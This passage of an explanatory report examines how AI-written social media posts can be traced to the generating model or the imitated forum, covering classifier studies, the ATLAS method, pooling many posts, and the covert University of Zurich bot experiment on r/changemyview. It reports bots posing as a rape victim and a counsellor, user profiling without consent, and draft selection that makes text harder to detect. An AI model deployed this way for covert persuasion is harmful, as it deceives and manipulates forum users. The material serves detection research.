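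The ratio stays the same if the two groups overlap. At a distance of 0.8, the best possible accuracy is 90% for the forum and 30% for the generator. A researcher who measured only generator attribution would conclude that the classifier usually fails, although it would name the right forum nine times out of ten. Diwan and colleagues could not have seen such a difference in their data because each subreddit had only one bot.

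The example also matters for abstention. Suppose the six generators are only nearly identical, and a classifier gives a comment these probabilities:

| Forum | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/wallstreetbets | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| r/askscience | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The most likely generator imitates r/askscience, but it leads the next generator by only 0.02, so a rule based on the gap statistic would probably abstain. Adding up the generators' probabilities for each forum puts r/wallstreetbets ahead by 0.28. An investigator who wants to identify the community should therefore combine the generators before deciding whether to abstain.

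In the reverse case, an operator prompts a single model to imitate ten forums, so identifying the generator does not help to identify the forum. If the forum's name in the prompt had no effect on the output, the ten imitations would be identical and no classifier could pick the right forum more than 10% of the time. The imitations from Ghaffari and colleagues' shared model were somewhat easier to tell apart than that. Generator attribution depends on how much the models differ, and community attribution on how much the imitations differ, and either difference can be large when the other is zero.

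### How alike real generators are

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 10,000 responses per generator and tested them on new responses. The table shows the results for increasingly similar generators.

| Generators to tell apart | Accuracy (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek | 97.1 | 20 |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8 | 25 |
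| One model at five temperatures | 37.9 | 20 |
| One model choosing from all words, or only from the most probable | 50.0 | 50 |

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. Changing it technically makes a new generator, but one that is hard to distinguish from the old one. Classifier accuracy on the last pair is exactly at chance. This doesn't prove that the two generators are identical, because measured accuracy only sets a minimum for how much they differ, and a better classifier might find a difference.

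Modarres and colleagues also found that models from the same family are hard to tell apart. They could distinguish Llama 3.1 8B from its 70B version only 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a simple classifier correctly identified the model's family for 80.4% of texts but the individual model for only 49.6%. This resembles the example of the six generators, with model families in place of forums.

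A model is recognisable largely by its choice of words. When Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation from the five chatbots' responses and shuffled the words, a classifier still identified the right chatbot 88.9% of the time. Fine-tuning a model on a forum replaces much of its usual vocabulary with the forum's, which may hide the generator while making the community easier to recognise.

The prompt affects how easily a text can be traced to the model that wrote it. When Sun and colleagues asked four small models for answers of at most 100 words, attribution accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without formatting lowered it to 91.4%. Restricting the content has a much larger effect. Modarres and colleagues attributed texts to eight model families, for a chance accuracy of 12.5%. They identified the correct family for 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice, but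 for only 35.9% of texts that the models had rewritten from a given text. Some propaganda operations also use models to rewrite existing texts. A prompt that specifies the opinion, slang and length of a Reddit comment may leave similarly little room for the model's own habits.

In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) argue that attribution can be impossible even with unlimited text. They use a framework from 1967 in which a learner sees every text that a source can produce, in any order, and must eventually settle on the right source. The learner cannot distinguish two models that can produce the same texts, even if one of them writes "puts" 20 times as often. The standard is severe because the order and number of the examples need not reflect how often the model writes them. Real posts usually reflect those frequencies, at least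 roughly, and Sun and colleagues' classifiers depend on this.

Their point about the number of candidates matters more in practice. They estimate that the number of possible generators doubles about every six months, even counting only openly available models, each fine-tuned on at most one new dataset. Checking a text against all of them soon becomes impractical. Community attribution avoids this problem because a thousand new models imitating r/wallstreetbets still count as one candidate community.

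### Comparing likelihoods with ATLAS

A classifier trained to separate model families can rely on any difference between its training texts, including ones that disappear when a company updates its model. ATLAS, which Ko and colleagues released in October 2026, learns how each family writes instead of training to tell the families apart. It then checks which family best explains a text.

ATLAS starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, and keeps its weights fixed. It learns an adaptation for each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama), consisting of a LoRA correction and a learned marker placed before the text. The families share one part of the correction, and each has its own version of the other part. The learned parameters amount to 0.33% of the model's total. Training uses the ordinary next-word objective, which makes each family's texts more probable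 under that family's adaptation. It does not reward ATLAS for choosing the right label.

To attribute a new text, ATLAS calculates the probability of each token under all five adaptations. If it then multiplied the probabilities for each family and picked the highest product, a single unusual token could decide the result. Suppose nine tokens are each twice as probable under GPT as under Claude, and the tenth, a rare name, is 1,000 times as probable under Claude. The first nine tokens favour GPT by 2⁹, or 512 to 1, so the rare name would give Claude the higher product.

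ATLAS limits how much each token can count by clipping. For a given token, the score of family k is

min(pₖ ÷ p₁, 1) × min(pₖ ÷ p₂, 1) × …

where pₖ is the token's probability under family k, and there is one factor for each competing family. The score is 1 if no other family explains the token better and approaches 0 if another explains it far better. ATLAS then averages the scores over all tokens. In the example, GPT gets nine scores of 1 and one of 0.001, for an average of 0.90. Claude gets nine scores of 0.5 and one of 1, for an average of 0.55, so GPT wins. The full system also repeats the calculation with three milder versions of the ratios and averages the results. GPT wins this example in all four.

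Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on MAABench, their own collection of 228,520 synthetic texts. They gave every model family the same prompts, built from details such as a news headline, so that a classifier could not identify a family by its subject matter. The training texts came from one version of each family and covered news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. The harder tests used three later versions, two new subject areas (patents and questions on the Stack Exchange forums), or both. The prompts for the new areas also asked the model to write as a particular kind of person, such as a member of an online question-and-answer community.

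| Test texts | ATLAS (%) | Next best method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject areas and versions | 99.72 | 99.58 |
| New subject areas | 97.97 | 95.31 |
| New versions | 84.30 | 71.98 |
| Both new | 74.27 | 65.27 |

Chance accuracy is 20%. Under familiar conditions, there is almost no room for improvement, so that test alone gives no reason to prefer ATLAS. ATLAS has an advantage when the models change, and much of it comes from clipping. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 training texts per family, clipping raised accuracy from 78.2% to 82.8% on new model versions and from 67.0% to 72.1% when both conditions changed.

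ATLAS also needs relatively few examples. With 1,000 texts per family, it reached 80.1% on new versions, higher than any competing method reached with the full set of about 30,000. This would help an investigator who can collect only a few hundred or a few thousand texts from each source.

The errors are uneven. With new subjects and versions, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude. It recognised more than 92% of Claude's own texts, but every family supplied the same number of texts, so at most about 57% of those it attributed to Claude came from Claude. An investigator who looked only at the average accuracy of 74% would place too much trust in an attribution to Claude.

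### How distillation spreads a style

Distillation means training one model, the student, on texts written by another, the teacher. Developers use it to give a small model some of the abilities of a larger one, and the student also picks up some of the teacher's style.

Sun and colleagues measured how strong this effect can be by fine-tuning two base models from different companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. If that classifier was close to the best possible, the distance between the fine-tuned models was only about 0.2, as in the example with the three comments. The researchers also fine-tuned two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. The classifier told these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

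In these experiments, the training text shaped the style far more than the base model did. If the same holds for forums, bots trained on r/wallstreetbets will become more alike even when different operators build them from different base models, and they will remain easy to distinguish from bots trained on r/askscience. The results of the Canadian experiments with sister models were consistent with this. The effect may be weaker for forums, though, because a subreddit's posts come from thousands of people, whose writing varies more than one chatbot's dialogues.

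A model distilled from another can inherit some of its teacher's writing traits and still have many of its own. Modarres and colleagues distinguished three student models from their teachers with accuracies of 75%, 78% and 99.6%.

Ko and colleagues used ATLAS to identify the teachers of six openly available student models. They trained it only on text from GPT, Claude and Gemini, and had each student write about 2,000 texts. They compared each text's probability under each adaptation with its probability under the unadapted model. They also adjusted the results using texts by Mistral and Llama, so that a family would not be identified as the teacher merely because its adaptation suited synthetic text in general.

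For all six students, ATLAS attributed the largest share of texts, from 63.3% to 93.6%, to the true teacher. Two students had the same base model, Qwen3-8B, but different teachers, and ATLAS correctly attributed 93.6% of one student's texts to GPT and 63.3% of the other's to Gemini. It also correctly identified GPT as the teacher of two students with different base models, so the base model evidently did not determine the attribution. However, ATLAS attributed more than a third of the Gemini student's texts to the wrong teacher, so this method needs many texts to be reliable.

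An earlier attempt, *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025), had less success. It trained GPT-2 students on the output of five possible teachers. Comparing a student's words with each teacher's was almost useless for identifying the teacher, and so was checking which teacher gave the student's text the highest probability. Sequences of parts of speech identified the teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, where chance is 20%. ATLAS may have succeeded with probabilities because it corrects for texts that are easy for any model to predict, but its students were also much more capable than GPT-2.

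Resemblance alone does not prove distillation. ATLAS attributed most texts by Kimi K2.6 to Claude when its only choices were GPT, Claude and Gemini. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) let Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 name any laboratory, and it correctly named Moonshot for 77% of Kimi K2.6's texts. Kimi K2.6's style can thus resemble Claude's and still be recognisable as its own.

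Some community models are trained by distillation. He et al., for example, fine-tuned theirs on answers that GPT-4o had written on behalf of eight subreddits. A generator test might well attribute all eight models to GPT, which would correctly identify the teacher but not help determine which subreddit each model represents.

Tracing a student to its teacher is also different from tracing a fine-tuned model to its base. *Matching Pairs*, an early attempt at the latter, traced eight of ten models correctly in 2023. Its purpose was to detect licence violations and model theft. Sun and colleagues' result suggests why this can be difficult from text alone. Little of the difference between Llama and Gemma remained after they had learned from the same dialogues, although 59.8% is still above chance. Identifying the base model would not distinguish the 108 Reddit bots from one another, because all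 of them were built on GPT-2.

### What a test for communities would need

In all of these tests, classifiers attribute text to models, model families or teachers, not to communities. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution to 18 languages. Its best methods reached an F1 of 0.93, but the possible answers were seven models and "human". A high score on any such test is no evidence that a classifier can recognise text imitating r/wallstreetbets.

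A matching test for communities would have to fine-tune every base model on every community's posts, so ten subreddits and four base models would require 40 generators. Researchers could check whether a classifier had learned only one bot's quirks by training it on the output of three base models and testing it on the fourth, leaving out each model in turn. At the $26 that Dawkins and colleagues paid for their most expensive model, all 40 would cost about $1,000.

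Every generator should respond to the same prompts, as in MAABench. The test should include new subjects and, instead of new model versions, forum posts from later years, because a forum's slang changes much as a company's models do. It should also include one model prompted to imitate all ten subreddits, a few subreddits outside those ten, and comments as short as real ones. The shortest texts in MAABench have about 90 words, several times as many as a typical one-line reply.

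Researchers could then report accuracy for the generator and for the community on the same texts. If a classifier usually identified the right subreddit but picked among that subreddit's four generators at random, the result would be a real case of the example with identical generators.

MAABench already contains some suitable material. Its prompts for Stack Exchange questions name the forum, so researchers could check whether a classifier can identify the forum from the synthetic question. The test would be easy, however, because the prompts also give the question's title and subject tags.

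ATLAS could learn one adaptation per community instead of one per model family. Zarcone and Kopf's method of scoring texts with a separate GPT-2 for each subreddit was an early version of this idea, without the clipping. Clipping may not help, because a single word is often the best evidence of a community. Suppose a 20-token comment contains "puts", which is 20 times as probable under r/wallstreetbets as under r/personalfinance. Twelve ordinary words are each 1.2 times as probable under r/personalfinance, and the other seven are equally probable under both. Multiplying the probabilities favours r/wallstreetbets by about 2 to 1. With clipping, r/personalfinance scores higher, at 0.95 to 0.90, because "puts" can count for no more than one token. But the same limit would protect against a misleading word, such as a stray mention of puts in a comment from another forum, so researchers would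 have to test both versions.

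## Pooling many posts from one campaign

The word "puts" is strong evidence for r/wallstreetbets, but most comments on that forum don't contain it, so an investigator with a single comment probably won't find it there. A campaign has to publish many posts to have much influence, and each post gives the investigator another chance to find such a word.

### How the evidence adds up

Suppose again that 20% of comments on r/wallstreetbets contain "puts", compared with 1% on r/personalfinance, and that an account imitates one of the two forums perfectly. A comment is 20 times as likely to contain the word if the account imitates r/wallstreetbets. A comment without it slightly favours r/personalfinance, by 99 to 80. These ratios multiply across comments if the comments are independent, meaning that for a given source, the wording of one doesn't help predict the wording of the next.

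Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-likelihood ratio of a post x is

ln(p(x) ÷ q(x))

where p and q are the post's probabilities under the two sources. Here it is 3.00 for a comment with "puts" and −0.21 for one without. The investigator adds up the values for all the posts and names the first source if the total is positive. This table shows the possible results for ten comments.

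| Comments with "puts" | Sum of log ratios | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.13 | 8 to 1 for r/personalfinance |
| 1 | 1.08 | 3 to 1 for r/wallstreetbets |
| 2 | 4.29 | 73 to 1 for r/wallstreetbets |
| 3 | 7.50 | 1,800 to 1 for r/wallstreetbets |

If the two forums are equally likely, an investigator who looks only for this word will be wrong about 40% of the time with one comment and about 10% of the time with ten.

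A general limit on the error uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, written ρ (rho), which measures how much two sources overlap. To calculate it, multiply each possible post's probabilities under the two sources, take the square root, and add up the results for all possible posts. The coefficient is 1 if the sources are identical and 0 if they never write the same post. For the two generators that could write only "Buy the dip", "Hold" and "Sell everything", it is

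√(0.5 × 0.3) + √(0.3 × 0.3) + √(0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.97

For two equally likely sources and n independent posts, the best method's error satisfies

error ≤ ½ × ρⁿ

The best method picks the source under which the posts are more probable, so it is wrong whenever they came from the other one. Its error is half the sum, over every possible set of posts, of the smaller of the two sources' probabilities. The smaller of two probabilities is at most the square root of their product, so the error for one post is at most ½ρ. If the posts are independent, their probabilities multiply, and so do the overlaps.

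| Posts | Largest error, ρ = 0.97 (%) | ρ = 0.98 (%) | ρ = 0.99 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 45.2 |
| 50 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 18.3 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

With ρ at 0.98, a single post is close to useless, but 200 posts leave an error of at most 0.9%. The true error can be well below the bound. For one comment from the three-comment generators, it is 40%, while the bound is 48.5%. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* uses a related quantity, the Chernoff information, which gives the exact rate at which the error shrinks as posts accumulate. In its analysis, the number of texts needed grows with the inverse square of the total variation distance, so sources half as far apart can require four times as many posts.

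The same paper tested pooling with a simple classifier based on word counts. Its AUC for separating organic from synthetic text rose from 73% with one text to 97% with two. If the classifier's scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent text would raise the AUC to only about 81%, so the rest of the gain must have another cause, perhaps that some texts appeared in both training and test pairs.

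Pooling posts could make a detector useful even if it misses most individual posts. The detector that Dawkins and colleagues trained caught only 12.9% of tweets by fine-tuned GPT-4o when set to flag 1% of organic tweets. Suppose an investigator collects 50 tweets from each account and reports any account with at least three flagged tweets. If the flags are independent, this rule catches about 96% of accounts run by the model and wrongly reports 1.4% of organic accounts.

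### When pooling misleads

All of these calculations require the sources to differ, since ρ is 1 for identical sources and the bound stays at 50%.

Dependence between posts is a more common problem. Suppose an operator runs ten prompts and gets 20 nearly identical posts from each. The 200 posts contain about as much evidence as ten, so with ρ at 0.98 the bound is 41% rather than 0.9%. An investigator who treats the posts as independent will also be badly overconfident. If one post happens to favour the wrong source by 3 to 1, 20 copies of it appear to favour that source by about 3.5 billion to 1.

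Posts in a shared thread have a milder version of this problem. If 20 replies are all about income tax, a classifier may count the subject as 20 separate pieces of evidence for r/personalfinance. The investigator could instead calculate how probable each reply is given the thread, so that words the thread makes likely count for little. Another option is to treat each thread as a single post. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* also gives a formula for dependent texts, which requires more texts as the dependent groups get larger and the dependence gets stronger.

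Organic posts in the pool weaken the evidence and can reverse it. If 10% of the posts come from the campaign and the investigator can't tell which, a total variation distance of 0.2 between two possible sources shrinks to 0.02. By the inverse-square rule, the investigator may need 100 times as many posts.

Real comments mixed into the pool can reverse the answer. Suppose a pool of 100 comments contains 60 by a bot that imitates r/personalfinance and 40 by real members of r/wallstreetbets. About nine of the comments will contain "puts", and the sum will favour r/wallstreetbets by more than 1,000 to 1. With this word alone, about 30 real comments are enough to make the sum favour r/wallstreetbets.

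A campaign's own posts can dilute the evidence too. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation for testing campaign detectors on the messaging app Telegram, disguises each campaign channel with the title, description and style of another channel. Each campaign channel publishes ten ordinary posts a day about real headlines and pushes the campaign's message at only four times of day. If it posts once at each of those times, about 70% of its posts are unrelated to the campaign's aims. A language model writes these ordinary posts, so they still help with detection and generator attribution. They may also help to identify the borrowed style, but pooling several channels would mix several styles.

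Pooling is most dangerous when the true source is not among the candidates. Suppose an investigator considers only r/wallstreetbets and r/personalfinance, but the account imitates a third forum, where 8% of comments contain "puts". On average, 100 comments will favour r/wallstreetbets by 78 to 1, and 200 by about 6,000 to 1. More posts make the wrong answer look more certain, and abstaining when the two leading candidates are close will not help, because the gap between them keeps widening.

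However, a large pool also lets the investigator check whether either candidate fits, which a single comment doesn't. If the account imitated r/wallstreetbets perfectly, about 20 of 100 comments would contain "puts", and the chance of eight or fewer would be less than 1 in 1,000. Eight would be even less likely from an imitation of r/personalfinance. The investigator should therefore reject both candidates. But no real imitation is perfect, so with enough posts this check would also reject the right community. The investigator has to decide in advance how large a mismatch to tolerate, preferably by measuring how far known imitations differ from their communities.

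### Finding posts that share a source

Before pooling posts, an investigator needs some reason to think they come from the same campaign. Account behaviour can provide that reason when the text does not. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2024) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They posted stolen images and replied to and retweeted one another. This coordination made the accounts detectable, although the best available text classifiers could not distinguish them from accounts run by people.

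Strict rules for grouping posts may leave little to pool. *Multi-Modal Embeddings for Isolating Cross-Platform Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) grouped posts by topic, social connections and time, requiring each post to be within 52 seconds of another in its cluster. This produced 591 clusters containing 2,098 posts, about 3.5 each. The largest cluster had 24 posts, which would leave a bound of 31% at a ρ of 0.98. Most clusters consisted of identical text posted at different times. Copies are good evidence of coordination but add almost nothing to attribution by language. Pooling everything an account has written would usually give a larger sample.

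Language models can express the same message in many ways, which makes it harder to group posts by similar wording. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, in *Lost in Transformation*, looked instead at how classifiers labelled messages over time. They found that even unreliable classifiers could reveal a campaign, provided it spread a large amount of artificial content at once.

### The Münster study

Grimme, at the University of Münster, extended this approach in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (*PLOS ONE*, 25 November 2026). The study combines a detector's results for many messages to look for "micro-campaigns".

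For the controlled part, Grimme used GPT to write messages and planted them in streams of real posts. Grimme could then check the results against a known answer, which real campaigns rarely provide. An earlier method from the same university, proposed by Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues in *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, assembled artificial campaigns from parts of original ones. It was meant to make up for the shortage of test data caused by platforms' restrictions on sharing.

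Grimme then compared several detectors on individual messages and found that RoBERTa performed best. Finally, Grimme grouped the detector's results by user, time and topic, which revealed clear patterns in the planted campaigns.

An invented example shows why the grouping helps. Suppose a stream has 1,000 posts an hour and a detector wrongly flags 2% of organic posts. A normal hour will have about 20 flagged posts, usually between 11 and 29. An hour with 60 stands out, even though nobody can say which of them are synthetic. If 45 of the 60 concern a single new topic and come from a dozen accounts, the investigator has a likely campaign to examine. Counting flags is a rough form of adding log-likelihood ratios, with every flag weighted equally.

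A small or slow campaign would be harder to find. Five extra flagged posts an hour would be within the normal variation, so the investigator would have to follow the accounts for longer.

### What confirms the election findings

Grimme applied the method to posts from the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. Unlike the planted campaigns, these posts had no labels showing which were AI-generated. The detector found planted GPT messages, so the method can work, but the election posts could have come from other models, including fine-tuned ones that are much harder to detect. Trokhymovych and colleagues say detectors often fail on real social media because such labels are missing.

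The number of flagged posts could also rise for organic reasons. If people started writing about new subjects and this raised the hypothetical detector's false-alarm rate from 2% to 3%, the apparent amount of AI-generated content would rise by half while the real amount stayed the same.

Grouping by user doesn't remove this problem, because false alarms also cluster. Some people write formally, and some accounts post only headlines. If the detector flags 10% of such a user's organic tweets instead of 1%, that user would have an 89% chance of being reported under the earlier rule of three flagged tweets in 50. Breaking news can likewise make thousands of people post similar things in the same hour.

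Independent evidence indicates that AI-driven campaigns were active in the election. DW's *AI-driven bot network tried to help Trump win US election* (2024) describes a network on X that the researcher Elise Thomas discovered and called "big, but crude." Linvill and Warren's 686 accounts were active in the same year. In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that machine-generated text had become more common in real disinformation after ChatGPT's release. This evidence makes the increase Grimme found plausible, but it doesn't confirm that any particular group of election posts was synthetic.

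The method can be tested directly if Grimme's data include any of the accounts that Thomas or Linvill and Warren identified, because it should rank those accounts near the top. It could also be run on posts from the 2020 election. Very little of that text could have been synthetic, so almost every campaign the method found would be a false alarm. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) covers the spread of AI-generated text and images during the 2024 election. A comparison with its results would be weaker evidence, because two detectors can make the same mistakes.

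Confirming that a campaign exists would not identify its operator. The Weizenbaum Institute suggests that campaigns with larger scale, more elaborate content and more sophisticated disguise usually cost more, so these features hint at an operator with greater resources. Language models have made large amounts of varied text cheap to produce, so scale is probably a weaker clue than it used to be.

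### Pooling posts to identify a community

Grimme's grouping is used for detection, and the Münster study did not test it for community attribution. That use is inferred from the mathematics and from experiments on other tasks. An investigator could replace the detector with a community classifier and, for each candidate community, add up the classifier's log probabilities across an account's posts. Starting with individual accounts would be safest because the accounts in one campaign may imitate different communities.

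The best classifier for the 108 Reddit bots named the right subreddit for 44% of comments. If it were equally accurate for one particular bot and assigned no more than 10% of that bot's comments to any single wrong subreddit, it would assign about 22 of 50 comments to the right subreddit and at most about five to any other. Even simply choosing the most frequently named subreddit would then almost always give the right answer.

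But pooling only removes errors that vary from one comment to the next. If the classifier assigned 45% of the r/science bot's comments to r/askscience and 30% to r/science, the vote would be wrong more often as the number of comments grew. We therefore can't tell from the overall accuracy of 44% how many of the 108 bots pooling would identify correctly. To find out from Diwan and colleagues' data, a researcher could draw sets of 20 or 50 test comments by the same bot, with no more than one from each thread, and count how often the combined answer was right.

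Pooling should also make style more useful. Features such as the rate of commas, which a single comment is too short to measure, become reliable over thousands of words.

Grouping posts by topic helps to reveal a campaign, but it could be a mistake when identifying the community they imitate, because a classifier that relies on subject might assign the whole group to one forum. The investigator would do better to separate the accounts and include their posts on other subjects.

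## The University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a debate forum with almost 4 million users. One was a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on the forum's own comments, so it imitated the community it was meant to persuade.

People post on r/changemyview to explain a view and have it challenged. Every direct reply must dispute at least part of that view. Posters award a delta (Δ) to comments that persuade them to reconsider, so the deltas form a public record of which comments changed someone's mind.

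### From a post to a comment

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous extended abstract. They first used a model to filter out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 to answer, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B each wrote some of the comments in the generic and personalised conditions. In the generic condition, they received only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, a fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote all the comments. Its training data consisted of comments that had earned deltas before the experiment, so it learned from the forum's most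 persuasive comments rather than typical ones.

The program generated 16 drafts for each post. A language model compared the drafts in pairs and picked the better one from each pair, leaving a single draft after four rounds. A researcher checked this draft for harmful content. One of the accounts then posted it after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours, centred on about 15 minutes.

### How choosing among drafts changes the style

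Selection can turn a rare trait into a common one. Suppose 5% of a model's drafts open with a personal story, and the judge always prefers a draft that does. The posted comment will lack a story only if all 16 drafts lack one, so the share of posted comments with a story is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

A weaker preference has a smaller effect. If the judge picks the draft with the story in 60% of the pairs where only one draft has it, the four rounds raise the share from 5% to about 10%. Selection can also remove a trait. If half the drafts contain forum slang and the judge always prefers drafts without it, about one in 65,000 comments will contain slang.

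A classifier trained on the posted comments would learn patterns from the judge's selection as well as from the model's writing. An investigator who somehow obtained the fine-tuned model but didn't know about the judge would train on the wrong mix of text. Pagan and colleagues found that keeping the most human-looking of 20 replies made their models' text harder to detect, which suggests that selection matters. The Zurich abstract doesn't give the judge's criterion, which was presumably persuasiveness. Selecting for persuasiveness could have made the comments either more or less like the forum's. For example, a judge that gave informal writing low scores would have undone part of the fine-tuning.

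The judge may also have favoured one of the three models in the generic and personalised conditions. If most of the winning drafts came from Claude, generator attribution would correctly name Claude for most comments, and an investigator might never suspect that the operator also used two other models.

### Delta rates

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts. They left out posts that someone later deleted, which reduced the sample to 478.

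| Condition | Comments that earned a delta (%) | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0 | 13 to 25 | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 16.8 | 12 to 23 | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned | 9.0 | 5 to 14 | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 2.7 | 2 to 3 | | |

The percentiles compare each condition with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. Experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. The human baseline covers direct replies by anyone, including hurried ones, whereas each AI comment was chosen from 16 drafts.

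The fine-tuned model did worst of the three conditions. The confidence intervals imply about 160 posts per condition, so the fine-tuned model earned roughly 14 deltas, compared with 27 in the generic condition. If the two were equally persuasive, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Fine-tuning may not be the cause, because the generic condition used three models, which gave the judge more variety to choose from.

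Another possibility is that the fine-tuned model learned to supply less information. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) attribute AI's advantage over skilled debaters and canvassers to how much information it can supply quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. A model trained on people's comments might have learned a similar limit.

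These rates apply to people who had asked for counter-arguments. Covert persuasion of people who haven't asked may be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

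According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), the baseline also assumes that nobody else on the forum was using AI. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) estimates that machine-generated text was rare across 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024 but reached 9% in some communities in some months. If r/changemyview also had machine-generated comments, and they persuaded people as well as the researchers' comments did, the true human rate would be below 2.7%. A community classifier trained on the forum's supposedly organic comments would also have machine-generated text in its training data.

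### Three different counts

The researchers later reported larger totals. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025) gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. That is a rate of 7.7%, lower than in any of the three conditions.

The two sets of figures cover different periods and different posts. The researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was "still ongoing", and its rates exclude deleted posts. With about 160 posts per condition, those rates imply about 70 deltas on the 478 posts. The other 1,305 comments would then have earned about 67 deltas, or 5%. Many of these comments were on posts that later disappeared, and some of the posters may have left before awarding a delta.

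Leaving out the 583 deleted posts, more than half of the total, could therefore have inflated the rates. If none of them had earned a delta, the combined rate for all 1,061 posts would be about 6.6%. That is still more than twice the human baseline, although the abstract doesn't state whether the baseline also excludes deleted posts.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed a public archive of the comments and counted 1,532, posted by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. Almost every comment was in a separate thread, so follow-up replies cannot explain why the later totals are so much larger than 1,061. Some of the difference may come from comments posted after the researchers wrote the abstract, and some from other subreddits, since the archive covers five. The archive has 251 fewer comments than the researchers' own total. No published account appears to reconcile all three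 counts.

### Who noticed the bots

The researchers write that the forum's users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". It is believable that users didn't notice, since other studies have found that people are poor at recognising fine-tuned text, but their silence is weak evidence of this. When the moderators later announced the experiment in the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), they had to explain that Rule 3 didn't prevent members from discussing the fake accounts in that thread. Anyone who suspected a bot earlier may have thought that the rules forbade saying so on the forum.

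Reddit's automated systems shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts within two weeks, as The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports. A shadow-banned account can still use the site, but other people don't see its posts. The other 13 accounts remained active.

A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said Reddit hadn't known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, because a spam filter can flag a suspicious account without establishing that a language model wrote its comments, let alone who was running the account.

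### Disclosure and its aftermath

The experiment became known because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university and asked it to oppose publication. After more than a month of discussions, the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April.

The moderators objected to the deception and to the profiling of members without their consent. The bots had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A second report, 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, reproduces the prompt for the profiling model. In that prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

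The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the complaint, the principal investigator received a formal warning and the committee promised stricter reviews. In its reply to the moderators, the university argued that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate.

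Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data. They also withdrew public access to the abstract, but Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy and links to it in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

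Even then, it remained unclear which organisation, if any, was responsible. The moderators know the principal investigator's name but agreed not to publish it. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the study began, and that none of its researchers or students were involved while it ran. But the abstract cites approval from the university's ethics committee. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that her office didn't know whether the university or individuals had conducted the research.

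### What the archived comments reveal

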